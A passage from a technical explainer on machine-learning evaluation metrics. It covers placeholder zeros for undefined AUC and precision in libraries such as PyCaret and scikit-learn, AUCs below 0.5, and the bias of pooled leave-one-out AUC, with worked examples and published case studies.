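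A simpler calculation points to the same fault. Baygin and colleagues rearrange the accuracy formula to find the prevalence implied by a set of scores:

prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall).

For this paper, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.48, which matches the set of 244 positives and 262 negatives, while the original data have a prevalence of 0.13. The formula is unreliable if recall and specificity are nearly equal, because rounding then has a large effect.

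#### Blood vessels and skin lesions

In earlier work, Fazekas and Kovács examined 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. The useful part of each image is a disk inside a rectangular frame. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the disk, where any program can easily rule out vessels. Including these pixels raises accuracy and specificity, but many papers did not say whether they had included them. About 30% of the reported scores were impossible with or without these pixels. Each of the others was consistent with only one of the two methods, and papers had ranked programs by scores that were not comparable.

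They also looked at ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that might be typos. The other two had more serious problems. One reported accuracies higher than both recall and specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The other averaged its scores over both classes in an unusual way that made "recall" the same as accuracy.

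#### What a failed test means

A failed test proves that the scores do not fit the assumed experiment, but the mistake may be in the assumption. Baygin and colleagues show this with a set of scores averaged across folds, which fails the test when treated as the result of one pooled test set but passes when treated as averages.

This is also a reason for caution about some high error counts. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that an earlier audit by the same researchers found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software faults. The earlier audit used an older method, DConfusion, which Fazekas and Kovács warn can raise false alarms because it ignores averaging over folds. This may account for some of the 22. In other papers that DConfusion flagged, the authors confirmed a typing error.

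The newer test for fold averages avoids these false alarms but covers only accuracy, recall, specificity and the average of recall and specificity. Of these, the lead-scoring study reports only accuracy and recall. For quadratic discriminant analysis, those two scores are consistent with a specificity of about 0.971, so the test would probably miss the error that is apparent from F1. The test also doesn't cover AUC, so a reader would have to check AUC against the limits set by recall and specificity.

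## Undefined scores and the zeros that software prints instead

Some published scores fail these checks because they were undefined. Recall, precision and AUC are all fractions, and a fraction has no value when its denominator is zero. Software often prints 0 in that case, and sometimes when a calculation fails for an unrelated reason. In a table of results, these placeholder zeros look the same as real ones.

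### When each measure is undefined

| Measure | Denominator | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Flagged cases | The model flags nobody |
| Recall | Positives | The test data contain no positives |
| Specificity, false positive rate | Negatives | The test data contain no negatives |
| AUC | Pairs of one positive and one negative | Either class is missing |
| F1, from the counts | 2TP + FP + FN | There are no positives and the model flags nobody |

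Precision is undefined when the model flags no one at its threshold, so lowering the threshold until it flags someone gives precision a value. Changing the model or its threshold can't fix an undefined recall or AUC, because the problem is in the test data.

Printing 0 for an undefined score makes it look like the worst possible result. A model that flags five cases, all of them negative, has a precision of 0 / 5, and 0 is the right score because every alarm was false. A model that flags no cases has raised no false alarms, but software often gives it the same 0. Similarly, a recall of 0 normally means that the model missed every positive, but software may also print it when the data contain no positives.

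For that reason, some people would count recall as 1 when there are no positives. A commenter on GitHub noted that for balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity when there are two classes, counting the missing recall as 1 gives a different result from leaving it out. With a specificity of 0.95, balanced accuracy would be 0.975 if recall counts as 1, 0.95 if it is left out, and 0.475 if the software fills in a 0.

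Scikit-learn lets the user choose what value to return when precision or recall is undefined. Its test file *test classification* covers four settings: 0 with a warning, 0 without one, 1, and NaN ("not a number"), a special value for a result that does not exist.

### Folds without positives

A whole test set rarely lacks positives, but a single cross-validation fold easily can. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are positive and a developer divides the cases at random into ten folds of 100. The chance that a given fold contains no positives is

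(900 / 1,000) × (899 / 999) × … × (891 / 991) ≈ 0.35,

where each of the ten factors is the chance that one more positive lands outside the fold. On average, three or four of the ten folds would have no positives. Only about one random split in 2,600 would put a positive in every fold.

| Positives among 1,000 cases | Folds | Chance that a given fold has none | Average number of folds with none |
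|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The problem is worse if the data file lists all the positives first and the developer cuts it into consecutive blocks. All 10 positives then fall in the first of the ten blocks, so AUC is defined only for that block. The model tested on it was trained only on negatives.

Stratified folds solve the problem here, since each fold gets exactly one positive. When there are fewer positives than folds, some folds will still have none, as at least two would with eight positives and ten folds. One positive per fold is also very little data, because the fold's AUC is then just the share of its 99 negatives that score below a single positive case.

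### What libraries return when a class is missing

Software libraries disagree about what to return for AUC when the labels contain only one class.

| Library | Result |
|---|---|
| Scikit-learn before version 1.6 | An error |
| Scikit-learn from version 1.6 | NaN, with a warning |
| TorchMetrics 0.10 | 0, with a warning |
| TorchMetrics, current documentation | 0 in a worked example |
| Burn 0.21.0 | 0, with a warning in the log |
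| yardstick 1.3.0 | NA, the missing-value marker in R |
| scikit-fingerprints | NaN by default, or an error or a number of the user's choice |

In older versions of scikit-learn, the AUC function stopped with an error, such as the one from version 0.19.2 that Emmanuel-Lin posted on Stack Overflow in *cross val score is not working with roc auc and multiclass*. According to scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.6* (2024), the function now returns NaN with a warning. But in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, the function that plots the share of missed positives against the false positive rate still stops with an error if a class is missing. A script that calls both functions can therefore get NaN for the AUC and then crash.

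TorchMetrics calculates scores for models built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The version 0.10 documentation, TorchMetrics' *AUROC*, calls AUC "meaningless" when a class is missing, but the function still returns 0. The current documentation, Lightning AI's *AUROC*, has dropped that note from its description of the two-class measure, but one of its examples still shows a 0. The example has four cases and five classes, and calculates an AUC for each class against all the others. The fifth class never occurs. The five AUCs are 1, 1, 0.3333, 0.3333 and 0, and the function reports their average as 0.5333. Without the missing class, the average would be 0.6667.

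Every case in that example has the same score for the fifth class. If the class had occurred even once, its AUC would have been 0.5, the value for any constant score. The 0 therefore comes entirely from the missing label.

The R package yardstick avoids the problem by returning a missing value, as the tests in *test prob roc auc* (2024) require. The chemistry library scikit-fingerprints adds a setting to scikit-learn's AUC function for data with only one class. Its *auroc_score* documentation explains that such data can easily arise in cross-validation when the classes are imbalanced. The function returns NaN by default so that cross-validation ignores the fold, but users can choose an error or a fixed number such as 0.5 or 1 instead.

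The documentation also includes a quick test for any library, which is to compute the AUC of three negatives with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the library returns a number, that number is a placeholder.

### How placeholders distort an average

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 in each of seven folds, and the other three folds contain no positives. The reported average depends on what the software does with those three folds.

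| Treatment of the three folds | Reported average |
|---|---|
| Counts them as 0 | 0.56 |
| Counts them as 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Counts them as 1 | 0.86 |
| Leaves them out | 0.80 |
| Includes NaN in an ordinary average | NaN |

A developer who saw only the average AUC of 0.56 might conclude that the model had learned almost nothing, and give up on it or spend weeks trying to improve it. The spread between folds reveals the problem, because seven scores of 0.80 and three of 0 have a standard deviation of 0.37. A developer who knows how many folds were empty can correct the average by dividing it by the fraction of folds that had a real score. Here seven of the ten did, and 0.56 divided by 0.7 is 0.80.

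When every model in a table uses the same folds, placeholder zeros shrink all the average AUCs by the same factor and leave the ranking intact. When models use different splits, the ranking can change. With ten folds, a model with an AUC of 0.90 and four empty folds averages 0.54, while a model with an AUC of 0.80 and three empty folds averages 0.56.

Comparing models on the same folds can still be misleading for precision, because precision is undefined in any fold where a model flags nobody, and the number of such folds can differ between models. Suppose a cautious model flags one person in each of five folds and nobody in the other five. Four of its five flags are correct, a precision of 0.80. If the software fills the undefined folds with zeros, the mean over all ten folds is only 0.40. A model that flags more people and has a precision of 0.50 in every fold would then appear more precise.

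Adding up the counts from all folds before dividing avoids this, since four true alarms out of five give a precision of 0.80 however they are spread across the folds. It works for recall too. Pooling scores across folds to compute AUC needs more care, because it compares cases scored by different models.

#### Averages over batches

Some libraries calculate scores during training, while the model works through the data in small batches. The source code of Burn, a machine-learning library for the programming language Rust, shows that it calculates an AUC for each batch, substitutes 0 if the batch has only one class, and adds the result to a running score. One of its tests checks that a batch of four positives scores 0.

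For a rare outcome, most batches may lack positives. At 1% prevalence, about 72% of random batches of 32 cases would have none. If the software counted those batches as 0 and the model's AUC were 0.80 in the remaining batches, the running average would be about 0.22. With batches of 256 cases, only about 8% would lack positives, and the average would be about 0.74. Changing only the batch size would therefore more than triple the displayed AUC.

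### The ridge classifier in PyCaret

An AUC can also be missing, and printed as zero, when both classes are present. PyCaret's binary classification tutorial for version 3.0.0 compares several models on one data set. The ridge classifier has an accuracy of 0.767, a recall of 0.550, a precision of 0.724 and an AUC of 0.0000. Linear discriminant analysis has nearly the same accuracy, recall and precision, but an AUC of 0.8055.

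The zero cannot be the classifier's AUC. Its accuracy, recall and precision together imply that about 35% of cases are positive and that its specificity is about 0.89. By the limits in the previous section, its AUC must be between about 0.49 and 0.95. Averaging over folds makes these limits approximate, but it could not bring the lower one close to 0. The true value is probably close to 0.81, because the two methods rank cases in almost the same order, as they did in the lead-scoring study.

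According to PyCaret's documentation, the tables show an AUC of 0.0000 for any model that does not support "predict_proba", the function that returns a probability for each class. The ridge classifier lacks this function because the regression it fits produces a score but not a probability.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so scikit-learn accepts either probabilities or the raw scores from a model's "decision_function". In an example in the documentation, the raw scores from a ridge classifier give AUCs of 0.82 to 0.944 for the five outcomes in an artificial data set. Each is within about 0.01 of the AUC of a logistic regression for the same outcome.

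PyCaret could already use these raw scores when combining several models into one. It uses each model's probabilities if they are available, otherwise its raw scores, and otherwise its yes-or-no predictions. The AUC column in the tutorial has no such fallback.

The convention is older than the tutorial. *This notebook is created using PyCaret 2.0* (2020) again lists an AUC of zero for the ridge classifier, with ordinary values for its other metrics.

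| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8263 | 0.7262 | 0.8139 | 0.8959 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.8263 | 0.7536 | 0.7938 | 0.8938 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.8236 | 0.7499 | 0.7920 | 0.0000 |

The ridge classifier's other scores put its AUC at no less than about 0.65, and its resemblance to discriminant analysis suggests about 0.89.

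#### First by accuracy, last by AUC

PyCaret's comparison function sorts models by accuracy by default. In the tutorial, the ridge classifier ranks first after normalization, which puts all the inputs on a common scale. Sorting by AUC instead would put it last, below a model that guesses at random.

The printed zeros also affect which top model or models the function returns for the next step of the analysis. A user who asks for the three best models by AUC will never get a ridge classifier, however well it ranks the cases. This matters especially for rare outcomes, where users have good reason to sort by something other than accuracy.

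#### Three zeros in one row

Rare outcomes also make placeholder zeros harder to recognize. A model that misses every positive has a genuine recall of 0, so an AUC of 0 beside it no longer looks unusual. *Classification example 2 using Health Data with PyCaret*, a 2021 blog post, contains a table with both zeros.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge classifier | 0.9822 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
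| Gradient boosting | 0.9816 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.8480 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.9795 | 0.0259 | 0.1347 | 0.8395 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.9794 | 0.0111 | 0.0534 | 0.0000 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.9657 | 0.1181 | 0.1022 | 0.8367 |

In *Classification example 2 using Health Data with PyCaret* (2021), the ridge classifier has zeros for recall, precision and AUC, and they probably mean different things. Its recall is a real zero, because the model found none of the positives. Its precision is probably 0 / 0, because a model that missed every positive may well have flagged nobody. Its AUC is missing because the model doesn't output probabilities. That AUC would probably be about 0.84, which is what discriminant analysis gets on the same data, so the model probably hasn't failed completely. The main fault is a threshold that is too high for an outcome affecting fewer than 2%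 of cases.

Gradient boosting has the same recall and precision, but it must have raised at least a few false alarms. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is −0.0012, and a model that flagged nobody would have a kappa of exactly 0. In the folds with false alarms, its precision is correctly reported as 0 because it is not 0 / 0.

The support vector machine's AUC of 0 is easier to rule out. Its recall is above zero, so it found at least one true positive, and a fold with both a true positive and a true negative cannot have an AUC of 0.

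### The 2024 scoring fault

In early 2024, PyCaret began to print an AUC of 0.0000 for models that do give probabilities. A user reported that every entry in the AUC column was zero in versions 3.3.0 and 3.3.1, though version 3.2.0 had worked properly. The user said anyone could reproduce the fault with the iris data, a standard teaching set of flower measurements.

A proposed repair, PyCaret's *Fix AUC metric*, includes a log from 12 March 2024 that shows what went wrong:

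1. PyCaret called scikit-learn's scoring code to calculate the AUC.
2. The scoring code asked PyCaret's pipeline, the chain of data-preparation steps that ends in the model, for probabilities.
3. One of the preparation steps tried to convert its input into a table. The input had two parts of different shapes, so the conversion failed.
4. PyCaret caught the error and used 0.0 as the score.

The log records the last step as "error score 0.0 has been returned instead". The failure happened before the model scored any cases, so the zero gives no information about how well the model ranks them.

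The proposal attributes the problem to PyCaret code that its developers had not yet updated for scikit-learn 1.4. That code used two settings to request probabilities or raw scores, while scikit-learn now used one. Thomas Fan, a scikit-learn developer, suggested replacing the old settings with the new one. The proposer tried this and got the error in the log.

Software can print a score of 0.0000 either because a model has no probability function or because the calculation failed. If only the ridge classifier and the linear support vector machine have zeros, the likely cause is that they give no probabilities. If every model has a zero, the calculation has probably failed.

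The version number alone does not show whether a table is affected. On 16 April 2024, someone reported on PyCaret's issue tracker that AUC did not work in 3.3.0 or 3.3.1. In another report from the same period, a user wrote that 3.3.1 had fixed AUC but that user-defined measures still came out as 0.0000. Someone who then tried 3.3.2 still had the AUC problem.

#### Recall equal to accuracy

A comment on the report about AUC mentions a second oddity, that recall equalled accuracy in every case. This happens whenever software averages the recall of each class, weighted by class size. Each class then contributes its number of correctly classified cases divided by the total number of cases, so the sum is the accuracy.

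That definition is reasonable for three species of iris, but it would be misleading for a rare outcome, because a model that flags nobody at 1% prevalence would have a "recall" of 0.99. This may happen with two classes as well. The March log contains a warning that scikit-learn had ignored the chosen positive class, here the label "MM", because PyCaret had called it with an average weighted by class size. Readers of a PyCaret table from this period should therefore compare the recall and accuracy columns before relying on either. If they match in every row, the table does not show how many positives the models found.

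### The glaucoma study

In their December 2025 glaucoma study, Takada and colleagues got anomalous AUCs from PyCaret. They tried to distinguish 119 patients with open-angle glaucoma from 35 patients with cataracts, using models based on four blood antibodies, age, sex and eye pressure.

Takada and colleagues do not give the anomalous values or explain them. They used PyCaret 3.0.1, which came before the versions in the 2024 reports, so the scoring fault is an unlikely cause. Missing probabilities are a more likely cause, because the sixteen classifiers included a ridge classifier and a support vector machine with a linear kernel, the two models with an AUC of zero in the 2021 health table. This would explain two of the anomalies, but perhaps not all of them.

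They rebuilt all sixteen classifiers in scikit-learn with the same data preparation and the same five stratified folds. They used probabilities from the models that provide them and raw scores from the others, so every model has a real AUC. They also added a dummy classifier that guesses at random. Replacing only the zeros would have been quicker, but it would have mixed scores from two programs with possibly different folds and preparation steps.

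The random forest performed best and had an AUC of 0.852 after tuning. That is well above chance, although the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.76 to 0.90) because there were so few patients.

The study's other scores need a different baseline because the positive class, glaucoma, made up 77% of the sample. Average precision was 0.950, against a chance level of 0.77. The tuned model's F1 was 0.865. If this is the ordinary F1 for glaucoma, a dummy that flagged everyone would have scored slightly better, at 0.872. Comparing the model with the random dummy would not show this, because guessing with a fair coin gives an F1 of only about 0.61. The AUC is the study's best evidence that the model can tell the two groups apart, and without the rebuilt comparison it would have been missing or wrong for some of the models.

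### Zero, NaN or an error

Returning 0 has practical advantages. A training run may last for days, and its developer won't want it to stop because one batch had no positives. Programs can also sort and plot a column of numbers more easily than one with gaps. Zero is at least pessimistic, since nobody will deploy a model because of an AUC of 0.

Scoring precision as zero can be a sensible penalty when a model flags nobody, because the model is no use to someone looking for cases and a score of 1 would reward it for doing nothing. The same reasoning doesn't apply to AUC, which is undefined when the data contain only one class, so a zero would penalize the model for how someone divided the cases.

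A pessimistic placeholder can mislead too. With a placeholder AUC of 0, the ridge classifier loses every AUC comparison, even to models that may be worse. Zero is also a valid AUC, which a model gets when it scores every positive below every negative. A reader who knows that a library prints zeros for missing results may dismiss a real zero that points to a serious fault.

A placeholder of 0.5 is closer than 0 to what we would expect from a model we know nothing about. But it is harder to spot, because weak models often score 0.5, and it still lowers a good model's average.

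An error suits a final test set because the developer can't overlook it. If that set contains only one class, it has no AUC, and the developer needs to find out why. In cross-validation, however, a single one-class fold can stop the whole analysis, so users look for workarounds. When bloop asked for one on Stack Overflow, in *roc auc score only one class present in y true*, Dat Tran showed how to catch the error and continue. Tran said the score could also be set to zero, but advised against it and recommended stratified folds instead. PyCaret caught every error and substituted a zero, which turned a programming fault into a column of plausible-looking scores.

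Nobody can mistake NaN for a score. If it enters an ordinary average, the average also becomes NaN, and the developer has to deal with it. But some tools leave NaN out of averages automatically. Pandas, a popular Python library for tables, does this by default and would report 0.80 for the ten folds in the earlier example, without any sign that three had no score.

Returning NaN with a warning, as scikit-learn currently does, is therefore the best default for AUC, provided that the developer reports how many folds had a real score. A reader who sees an average of 0.80 "over the seven of ten folds that contained positives" can tell both that the model ranked well and that the split was poor. Stratifying the folds would usually have put positives in all ten.

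## When AUC falls below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5, including 0, can be a correct result rather than a placeholder. It means that positives scored below negatives more often than above them, and an AUC of 0 means that every positive scored below every negative. A model with no useful information should get about 0.5, so a much lower value needs another explanation. It may be chance, but more often the scores run in the wrong direction or the cross-validation compares scores that are not comparable. Occasionally, the model itself ranks cases backwards.

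### Luck in small test sets

If a model ranks cases at random, every order is equally likely. With one positive among 100 cases, the chance that it comes last, giving an AUC of 0, is 1 in 100. Two positives can occupy 4,950 pairs of places, so the chance that they take the bottom two is 1 in 4,950. With five positives, the chance of an AUC of 0 is about 1 in 75 million. Values somewhat above 0 are much more likely. With five positives, a random ranking gives an AUC below about 0.24 roughly one time in 40.

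Cross-validation produces several AUCs, so a very low one is more likely to occur by chance. If 1,000 cases include 10 positives, each of ten stratified folds has one positive and 99 negatives. A model that ranks at random has about a 10% chance of an AUC of 0 in at least one fold. A single zero is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but zeros in all ten folds cannot plausibly be due to chance.

### Reversed labels and scores

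Several coding errors reverse the whole ranking. A developer may code the labels so that 1 means healthy and 0 means ill. Many libraries return two probabilities for each case, one per class, and the developer may pass the wrong column to the AUC function. Low values of the score may also signal the outcome, as when blood oxygen is used to predict respiratory failure.

In each case, the positives' wins become losses and their losses become wins, while ties stay ties, so the AUC becomes 1 minus its correct value. In the six-case example from earlier sections, the positives won 6.5 of 8 pairs, for an AUC of 0.8125. After a reversal they win 1.5, and the AUC is 0.1875.

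Recall and accuracy help locate the error. The model in the 10,000-case example has a recall of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95 and, if its scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.96. If only the AUC calculation uses the wrong column, the AUC becomes 0.04 while recall and specificity stay the same. That combination is impossible because a model with those two rates must have an AUC of at least 0.76. If the flags are reversed as well, recall falls to 0.20 and accuracy to about 0.05, so the error is easy to notice.

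If the developer swaps the labels and also uses the other probability column, the two reversals cancel out and the AUC is still 0.96. But recall and precision now describe the common class. In this example, recall would be 0.95 and precision 0.998. A reader might mistake these for excellent results on the rare outcome, for which the model's precision is 0.139.

Average precision does a poor job of revealing a reversed ranking when positives are rare. If all 100 positives ranked below all 9,900 negatives, average precision would be about 0.005, compared with a chance level of 0.01. Either score would suggest a useless model, whereas an AUC of 0 clearly shows the reversal.

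### Automatic direction in pROC

The R package pROC can turn an AUC below 0.5 into one above it, as *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes. The pROC function that draws the ROC curve has a "direction" setting, which determines whether high or low scores count as signs of a positive. By default, pROC chooses the direction by comparing the median scores of the two classes. If the positives have the lower median, it treats low scores as signs of a positive.

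pROC's automatic choice of direction is convenient for a researcher who is exploring a blood marker and does not yet know whether the disease raises or lowers it, but it is a problem when a model's scores already have a fixed meaning. If high scores are supposed to indicate disease but the model ranks patients backwards, with a true AUC of 0.2, pROC reports 0.8.

The default also makes useless models look better than chance, because it reverses most AUCs that fall below 0.5 by chance and keeps those above it. The effect is small in a large test set. With 100 positives among 10,000 cases, models that rank at random would average an AUC of about 0.52. If each fold had one positive and 99 negatives, and the direction were chosen separately for each fold, they would average about 0.75.

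Nießl and colleagues found this error while rerunning the code from a 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues. That paper introduced SFMEB, a method for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. It compared SFMEB with five other methods on simulated data, where the right answers were known. Zhou and colleagues had not set the direction, so some of the AUCs were 1 minus the correct value.

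The error raised only the competitors' AUCs, so the paper understated the advantage of its own method, SFMEB. With the correct values, SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of 15 settings. Setting the direction explicitly would have prevented the error.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each case its own fold. Researchers with small data sets often use it because each model trains on nearly all the data. A fold with one case has no pair of positive and negative cases to compare, so the software calculates a pooled AUC from the scores of all the folds.

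Those scores come from slightly different models, and how the models differ depends on the cases' true labels. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) calls this problem distributional bias. Suppose 5 of 100 cases are positive.

| Held-out case | Positives left for training | Training mean |
|---|---|---|
| A positive | 4 of 99 | 0.0404 |
| A negative | 5 of 99 | 0.0505 |

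A baseline that ignores its inputs and predicts the training mean scores every positive 0.0404 and every negative 0.0505. It ranks the positive below the negative in all 475 pairs, so its AUC is 0. On a single test set, the same baseline would get 0.5. A baseline that predicts the negative of the training mean ranks every pair correctly and has an AUC of 1, although it also ignores its inputs.

In general, if a share μ of N cases is positive and the held-out case has label y (1 or 0), the training mean is

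(μN − y) / (N − 1).

It is lower by 1 / (N − 1) when the held-out case is positive. The gap shrinks as the data set grows but never disappears, and for these two baselines any gap determines the whole ranking.

Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues had already described the problem in 2018, in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*. Their example is a model that predicts 1 divided by the number of training positives, minus 1 divided by the number of training negatives. With 5 positives in 100 cases, it predicts 0.239 for held-out positives and 0.189 for held-out negatives, so its AUC is also 1. They warn that pooling can bias AUC in either direction.

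#### Why real models score too low

Real models usually behave more like the baseline that predicts the training mean. Their scores combine a general level, close to the training mean, with an adjustment for each case's inputs. A shift of 0.01 in the general level hardly matters when the adjustments are large, but when they are small it can determine which case scores higher in most pairs.

The table illustrates this for 5 positives in 100 cases. It assumes that scores are normally distributed within each class and that holding out a case changes only the overall level of the scores.

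| Standard deviation of scores within each class | Pooled AUC if the true AUC is 0.50 | Pooled AUC if the true AUC is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model with some real ability can therefore get a pooled AUC of 0, even though its scores would rank cases properly if they all came from one model.

Austin and colleagues tested three common models on random data, where the mean AUC should be 0.5. Logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the simulations. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour model both averaged 0.48, because their predictions were farther from the training mean.

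The AUC for logistic regression depended heavily on regularization, a penalty that shrinks the model's weights and so pulls its predictions towards the mean. The average AUC was 0.48 with the weakest penalty and 0 in every setting with strong penalties.

They also tested logistic regression on 49 data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They kept the two most common classes in each and drew 50 cases at random. Several data sets had a leave-one-out AUC of 0. After they corrected for the bias, no data set had an AUC below 0.4, so the zeros did not come from models that ranked cases backwards. The median AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The AUC changed little for data sets that were easy to classify.

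#### The effect of class balance

Rare outcomes make the bias worse when each fold contains a few cases rather than one. Austin and colleagues measured this with the baseline that predicts the negative of the training mean, which should have an AUC of 0.5. With four cases per fold, its average AUC was 0.88 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.76 when 50% were. With 100 cases per fold, in data sets of 250 to 300 cases, the average was still 0.55.

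Stratified folds remove the bias only if every fold can have exactly the same share of positives. In tests of logistic regression on random data with five cases per fold, the average AUC was 0.50 when 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of cases were positive. At 10%, an equal share would be half a case per fold, so some folds had one positive and others had none, and the AUCs were all below 0.45.

The number of folds can therefore change the pooled AUC a lot when the outcome is rare. With 5 positives in 100 cases, five stratified folds have one positive each. Every training set contains 4 positives in 80 cases, and the baseline that predicts the training mean has a pooled AUC of 0.5, as it should. With ten folds, only five can have a positive. The baseline gives a score of 4/90 to the positives and the 45 negatives in their folds, and 5/90 to the other 50 negatives. Each positive ties with 45 negatives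 and scores lower than 50, so the pooled AUC is 0.24.

Average precision does not reveal this bias either. In the leave-one-out example with 5 positives in 100 cases, the baseline that predicts the training mean has an average precision of 0.05, the same as a constant score. An earlier preprint of the paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), reports a precision-recall area of 0.25 for this baseline when half the cases are positive. Joining the curve's points with straight lines would give that value, but average precision would be 0.50, the chance level.

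#### Remedies

Austin and colleagues propose removing one more case from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out case. In the example with 5 positives, every training set then has 4 positives among 98 cases, and the baseline's AUC returns to 0.5. On random data, the AUC of logistic regression also returned to about 0.5 at every class balance they tested.

They describe the reduction in sample size as negligible, which is true of the total, but with 5 positives, each model that scores a negative loses a fifth of its positive examples. The result also depends on which positive is removed, so a developer with very few positives should repeat the procedure and average the results.

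An older remedy is leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one positive and one negative together. The same model scores both, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher. With 5 positives and 95 negatives, this means training 475 models instead of 100. Leave-pair-out does not rank all the cases together, so it cannot give a ROC curve. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this by also holding out pairs from the same class and ranking each case by how many others it outscores, as in a tournament. In their tests, this estimated AUC as reliably as ordinary leave-pair-out. It would take 4,950 models in this example.

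Averaging the AUCs of larger folds also avoids comparing scores from different models, but every fold must contain a positive case, and the average is noisy in small data sets.

Adjusting the scores afterwards is riskier. One adjustment expresses each held-out score relative to the scores that the same model gives its training cases. In the preprint, Austin and colleagues found that this worked for logistic regression but not for a model that copies the label of the single most similar training case. On random data, that model's adjusted AUC rose above 0.5 at every class balance, and above 0.8 when one class was rare. The model outputs only 0 or 1, so most of its scores are tied. The adjustment breaks the ties using the training mean, which depends on the held-out label.

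Another option is to use a different measure, such as the log score, which rates each predicted probability against the outcome. A commenter in *Recent paper*, a thread about the 2025 paper on the forum for the statistical software Stan, wrote that the bias is smaller for such measures. The example supports this. Under leave-one-out, the baseline that predicts the training mean has an average log loss of 0.210, about 6% worse than the 0.199 it would have if it predicted 0.05 for everyone, while its AUC falls from 0.5 to 0.

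#### Published analyses

The correction made little difference to the published models that Austin and colleagues re-examined.

| Prediction | Leave-one-out AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Premature birth, from vaginal bacteria | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Side effects of cancer immunotherapy, from immune cells | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, from blood tests (gradient boosting) | 0.818 | 0.824 |
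| Chronic fatigue syndrome, from blood tests (XGBoost) | 0.796 | 0.817 |

These models all had a fairly strong signal, and the bias matters most when the signal is weak. Papers with an AUC far below 0.5 are also less likely to be published, so the table may understate how often the problem affects unpublished work.

The bias can do more harm when a developer is choosing a model. In the immunotherapy data, heavily regularized models had a leave-one-out AUC of 0, although some were among the best after correction. A developer who relied on leave-one-out would therefore have rejected good candidates. Leave-one-out favoured much weaker regularization, and its best AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.845 for the corrected method, though part of that difference comes from the measurement rather than the model. Choosing the regularization in a separate inner round of cross-validation did not remove the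 bias.

### Pooled AUC with larger folds

Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation can have the same problem if the folds differ in their share of positives. Such differences are hard to avoid when each person contributes many cases, because the developer has to keep all of a person's cases in one fold.

One task in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) was to distinguish 66 native from 29 non-native readers of English by their eye movements, using 2,046 recordings of people reading a page. When the researchers shuffled the labels between readers to remove any real relationship with eye movements, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds. Assuming a chance level of 0.5 would therefore have underrated a model tested this way.

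Giving each fold a similar mix of native and non-native readers raised the average AUC to 0.48 or 0.49. The researchers also calculated a within-fold AUC, which compares only positives and negatives from the same test fold. With balanced folds and shuffled labels, it averaged 0.49 to 0.51 on every task where shuffling removed all the signal.

Their simulations gave similar results. When each simulated person belonged to one class and the data contained no signal, the pooled AUC averaged 0.43 or 0.44 with unbalanced folds, and 0.39 when one class was much smaller than the other. When people contributed cases of both classes, the pooled AUC averaged 0.49 or 0.50.

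Once the folds were balanced, the study's conclusions were nearly the same with pooled AUC as with within-fold AUC. Under each measure, 61 of the 116 combinations of task and eye-movement summary beat chance. Balancing the folds therefore removed most of the bias from pooled AUC.

### Low scores without an obvious fault

The same study reports low AUCs that neither reversal nor pooling explains. Mozaffari and Nadi tried to tell experienced programmers from beginners by how they read code, using 65 people. Nine of ten ways of summarizing the eye movements gave an AUC below 0.5, including one of 0.26. The AUCs were computed within balanced folds, and shuffling the labels gave average AUCs of 0.49 to 0.50. Mozaffari and Nadi looked for a cause but could not confirm one, and they declined to interpret the result.

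One known mechanism can produce AUCs below 0.5 in small samples. Suppose the experts and the beginners in a data set both average 10 on some measurement. One test fold holds a fifth of each group, and by chance its experts average 12 and its beginners average 8. The remaining experts must then average 9.5 and the remaining beginners 10.5. A model trained on them learns that low values indicate expertise, but in the test fold the experts have the higher values.

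This happens inside each fold, so computing AUC within folds does not prevent it. It also does not lower the average over many shuffled data sets, because in others the two groups differ by chance and the model scores above 0.5. The average under shuffled labels can therefore be 0.5 even when one particular data set has a very low AUC. The AUC of 0.26 was still unusual, since fewer than 1% of shuffles gave a value that low. But it was the lowest of ten results, and an extreme value is more likely among ten results than in one.

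### When the ranking really is backwards

A model can also rank new cases backwards because of a real mistake. Nießl and colleagues describe an example in MBCdeg, another method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. MBCdeg sorts genes into clusters, then selects one as the cluster of genes that do not differ. It usually worked well, but in some simulations where at least 55% of the genes differed, its AUC was often below 0.25. In those cases it had selected the wrong cluster, so it gave high scores to the wrong genes.

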